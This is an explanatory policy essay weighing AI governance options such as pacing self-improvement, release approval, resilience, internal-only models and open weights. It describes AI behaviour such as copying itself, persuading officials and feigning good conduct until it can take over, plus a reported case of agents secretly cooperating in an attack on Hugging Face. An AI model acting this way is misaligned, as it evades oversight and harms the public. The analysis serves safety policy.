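Anthropic wants to slow the most capable AI without banning it. In June 2026 it called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

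Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model. "Embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access, would check whether the company's precautions worked as described. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

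The most original proposal is to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime, and evaluators would have time to study the new one before it influenced its successors. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

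Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated the effect of such waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assuming that they applied to every improvement in a model. The longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. A wait therefore delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by about twice as much. Postponing a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

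Two more months would be valuable if researchers needed only a little longer to find a hidden goal or repair a monitor, but Lifland thinks alignment will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown might also slow China a little, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

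Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't account for the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write software and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still do a great deal of the later-stage training that most worries Hubinger, which is training on long tasks that involve influencing the world.

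Computing power is an imperfect measure too. California's law on large AI developers defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may eventually exclude models it was meant to cover.

OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, which would stop states from making their own AI laws, has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal describes this preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on, most of which don't exist yet.

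Companies can also abandon voluntary limits. Anthropic promised to stop training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped the pledge, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead". The 14-day trial could end for the same reason. A law would hold every company in a country to the same limits, so none could cite domestic competitors as a reason to abandon them.

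### Approval before release and rules for particular uses

Both accounts give reasons to require approval before release. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June Amodei compared leading models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests. Approval would give people who fear a takeover a second safeguard, after controls on training and internal use. People who fear premature deployment would see it as the last chance to find a shared fault before thousands of organisations depend on the model.

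But nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use. The same model may write poems in one place and schedule operations in another. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making developers responsible for uses they can't foresee. The premature-deployment account therefore also supports rules for the organisations that use AI.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most ambitious rules of this kind. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit, policing and the safe running of critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, ensure adequate accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The requirements were due to apply to most of these uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The new dates would be December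 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A delay would give organisations more time to become dependent on AI before the safeguards apply, which is what the premature-deployment account warns against.

Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation of how people use AI, but criticise two common features of it. One is classifying a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk, which treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that refuses claims. The other is recognising only "automated" and "not automated" decisions, which discourages intermediate arrangements, such as having a person review unusual cases. Both problems could lead an organisation to spend money on paperwork for harmless systems when it would be better spent on dangerous ones.

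The AI Act also exempts systems used solely for military purposes, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. An unreliable system with access to nuclear weapons could cause one of the few accidents capable of killing most of humanity. People who hold the premature-deployment account therefore have reason to want a separate rule that keeps AI out of launch decisions, even if the civilian rules work well.

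Self-driving cars show how a sector regulator can give safer companies a commercial advantage by taking unsafe competitors' cars off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor think the suspension was a large part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival.

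Such regulation works best when people can trace the harm. After a car crash, investigators can usually identify the vehicle and often the fault. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social-media algorithms have done, and governments have been slow to regulate them. Harm from a wrong AI diagnosis might be traceable, as in a car crash, but the gradual loss of doctors' skills would be harder to trace, like the harm from social media. To help with harms like these, a regulator has to collect evidence before anyone complains.

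Rules for deployment don't always slow it down. When the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, registrations and commercial uses rose quickly. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would have the national standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Because following them would be voluntary, the guidelines would do little about a careless hospital, but they could help a careful one that doesn't know what to check.

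### Resilience and recovery after harm

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, the capacity to suffer a shock and keep working, to be the main defence against AI catastrophes. It includes both preparing for shocks and repairing the damage. They prefer resilience to precautionary bans because the risks of AI are hard to identify before people use it.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides resilience policies into four groups. The first protects society generally, for instance by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, through technical expertise in government and research on risks. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of incidents. The paper argues that these three groups will help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth, which includes openly available models and several competing regulators,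 would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper favours pursuing this group cautiously and being ready to change course.

They also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability could turn out to be zero, and compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements showed that it would miss. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact to take those measurements, and the comparison is fair only if evidence about AI also arrives in time. The existing database of AI incidents draws on news reports, which leave out whatever journalists don't notice, and researchers know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI. Compulsory incident reports and better research would help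 fill these gaps.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that measures designed against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology. Its main concern is nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on downloadable models. With fewer suppliers, more organisations would depend on the same model and would fail if it failed. Only researchers at the few remaining companies could study the most advanced systems. If a model leaked anyway, society would be unprepared because it had relied on keeping the model secret. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training became cheaper.

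The point about shared dependence is sound. In the example of the 10,000 hospitals, a second supplier made a total failure a thousand times rarer. But that benefit depends on the second model failing for different reasons, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors. Competition between suppliers therefore offers less protection than it would if their models failed independently.

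The argument also applies to some measures much more than others. A licence that only three companies can get concentrates power, but a waiting period that applies equally to every developer need not. A ban on systems that nobody has built yet doesn't concentrate power either, provided that companies can still sell weaker ones. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation can therefore consistently support a limit on self-improvement.

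Liability, the duty to pay for harm, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should leave existing liability intact and let states set stricter safety rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough. In the largest disasters, the damage could exceed what the company is worth, and after a successful takeover there might be no court to sue in. Suppose a hypothetical company worth $500 billion takes a 10% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $500 billion, but the company's is only $50 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth.

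### Whether resilience can work against a superior adversary

Resilience relies on people surviving the initial damage and responding faster than it spreads. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, explains why many experts expect this to fail against a superintelligence. If an AI planned better than people do, it could outmanoeuvre every attempt to control it, for example by copying itself to other computers, persuading officials to protect it or making itself so useful that nobody dared switch it off. The paper comes from ControlAI and Conjecture, whose staff campaign for strict limits on superintelligence, but its description matches MIRI's argument.

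Safeguards that make accidents very rare may do little to stop a patient attacker, because accidents strike at random while an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disable a country's electricity, and engineers have a 99.9% chance of having closed each one. If an accident hits one of them at random, there is a 0.1% chance that it is open. An attacker able to check all 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one open.

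Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have AI too, and can check the same 1,000 weaknesses first. Defenders can also look inside a suspect model, which a human criminal would never allow. They add that before an organisation gives an AI control of something important, the AI must prove itself in less important work, which would expose a lack of common sense. But good conduct in that work is weak evidence about an AI that is waiting for more control before it misbehaves, and AI defenders help only if they are trustworthy. In the Hugging Face case, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but hundreds of others cooperated in secret.

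The argument against resilience is strong if such an adversary exists, but it does not establish whether one will. Resilience would still be useful against a takeover that begins with weaker systems. An AI that needs human workers, or has to steal computing power before it can act, would find a well-defended society harder to defeat. Resilience could then delay the takeover or force the AI to reveal itself, even if it could not defeat a mature superintelligence.

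### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

The accounts conflict most sharply over models that a company considers too dangerous to sell. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

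OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

Withholding a model protects the public from its mistakes. Hospitals can't come to depend on it, customers can't connect it to a power station, and criminals have to steal it before they can use it. Withholding the model would be enough if every serious danger came from public access.

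People who fear a takeover point out that a company can still use a model internally if it doesn't release it. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only. A company that earns nothing from selling its best model also has more reason to use it for research, which would speed up the process that people who fear a takeover most want to slow.

Using a model only internally also reduces scrutiny. Millions of users would no longer look for faults, and outside researchers could not test the model. Rival companies, the public and perhaps the government might not know how capable it was. Only the company's leaders could use it, which worries people who fear that humans will use AI to seize power. Amadori and colleagues describe a possible "snap coup" by whoever controls a superintelligence.

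A rough calculation shows how the two accounts can reach opposite answers. Suppose that withholding a model removes four-fifths of the risk from public use but raises the risk of takeover by a tenth, because fewer outsiders are watching. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, withholding would reduce the total harm as long as takeover was less than eight times as likely as a disaster from public use. If a takeover were 100 times as bad, withholding would help only if takeover was less than 8% as likely. (The figures are invented.)

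A company could withhold a model from the public without hiding it from everyone if there were embedded evaluators, compulsory incident reports and a waiting period before the model did research. Amodei's proposals cover internal use for this reason. Lifland thinks the proposals are too weak overall, but he supports both the evaluators and a government power to block internal deployment. Rules that apply only after public release let a developer keep a model secret, since the developer can avoid them by never releasing it. Withholding a model is therefore a much better policy when the law also covers internal use.

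### Staged release and open weights

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to selected testers, then to a limited number of customers, and later to everyone. This suits the premature-deployment account because frequent faults show up while few people depend on the model. But in the hospital example, a 30-day trial would have only a 3% chance of encountering the shared trigger, so later customers still need a way to work without the model.

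Staged release helps less against a takeover than against premature deployment. An AI that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking over would pass every stage and gain more access at each one. Staged release still gives researchers more time before the AI reaches weapons or infrastructure, and it lets the developer withdraw the AI while customers can manage without it. But the first stage takes place inside the company, and in a fast takeover the most important events would happen there, before the AI is released to customers.

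Open weights are a model's internal numbers, published so that anyone can download and run the model. A developer who finds a dangerous fault can publish a better version but can't make people use it, and anyone can try to remove the safeguards.

Under the premature-deployment account, releasing a model so that users can run their own copies has both benefits and risks. A hospital with its own copy can keep working when a supplier's servers fail, and can delay an update until others have tested it for faults. Independent researchers can examine the model in ways a company might not allow. But the hospital may also run an old version with faults that everyone else has fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a useful test, the "marginal risk" of a release, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. This risk is small for a model much weaker than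 those already on sale.

The takeover account gives a stronger reason to restrict open release. If one company's misaligned superintelligence could end human control, publishing the model would let a takeover start in thousands of places, and no waiting period would bind everyone who had a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if one were possible. The two sides could therefore agree to allow open release up to some level of capability, while disagreeing about what that level should be.

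### The cost of choosing wrongly

The table compares the main policies in two worlds, one where takeover is the main route to catastrophe and one where premature deployment is.

| Policy | If the takeover account is right | If the premature-deployment account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Could prevent the catastrophe, if other countries join | Loses useful AI, including tools for defence, and leaves existing systems as unreliable as before |
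| Waiting period before new models do research | Gains weeks or months, which may be too few | Costs little beyond slower progress, and gives testers more time |
| Approval before public release | May come too late if the AI can act inside the company | Catches frequent faults, but may miss rare shared ones |
| Sector rules | Slow the AI's access to important systems, but are no use if it can take access for itself | Prevent many disasters at the point where they would begin |
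| Resilience | Delays weak AI and fails against strong AI | Turns some catastrophes into survivable accidents |
| Internal use only | Leaves the main danger in place and hides it | Protects the public, but delays the discovery of faults |
| Open weights | Could make control impossible, and nobody can undo it | Reduce dependence on one supplier, but faulty copies remain in use |
| Independent audits and incident reports | May reveal a dangerous model in time | Reveal how often systems fail |

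The usual argument for erring towards restriction is that a government can repeal an unnecessary ban, whereas no one can recall a superintelligence that has taken control. An unnecessary ban would still do harm every year it was in force, for example by slowing medical research. The strength of the argument also depends on how well the restriction works.

Suppose a ban would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and a takeover would be 100 times as bad as losing them. A ban certain to prevent a takeover would be worthwhile if the chance of a takeover was above 1%. If the ban had only a one-in-ten chance of working, perhaps because other countries ignored it, the threshold would be 10%. If it also raised the risk of a different catastrophe, as bad as a takeover, by one percentage point because more organisations relied on fewer models, the threshold would be 20%.

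Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, and because it may be unclear whether a policy would help or do harm, and by how much. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove false. Audits and incident reports come first by that standard because they are useful under both accounts. The standard is less useful for superintelligence, because a government that waits for reasonable people to agree may act too late.

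### What the rival authors agree on

The two best-known opposing forecasts are *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who mainly wrote the first, expected AI to transform the world within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the second, expected gradual change like that from electricity. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

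Proponents of the two accounts have agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection. They also agreed that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of government decisions or of critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres. They thought rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, so the public should be told quickly about capabilities and safety incidents.

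They also agreed that alignment was unsolved. People should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. This rule follows the main recommendation of the premature-deployment account, but the reason for it, possible misalignment, comes from the takeover account.

They still disagree about what happens when AI surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will manage the effects of deployment even if alignment stays imperfect. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment essential. They also disagree about whether AI that automates its own research would improve explosively or be held back by the need to learn from the real world. *AI 2027* might eventually support handing important decisions to AI, once someone had rigorously shown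 that it was safe.

Two predictions that both sides shared have since become less plausible. In Asterisk, they all expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", and doubted that AI would make independent scientific discoveries by early 2029. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and METR had measured a doubling in the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This faster progress strengthens the case for the proposals on secrecy and auditing, which both sides supported even when they expected slower progress.

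The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adopts some of the same ideas. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

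The accord matches the joint essay most closely on auditing. Setting standards should also give the government some of the expertise the essay calls for. But none of the deadlines Reuters reported concerns whistleblowers, public incident reports or AI control of critical systems. Auditors could reveal a secret acceleration only if they saw internal models as well as public ones and were free to tell someone outside the company. The companies can also withdraw from the accord. According to Roll Call, Casar's complaint about such commitments is that no other industry gets to decide how much risk to take on everyone else's behalf.
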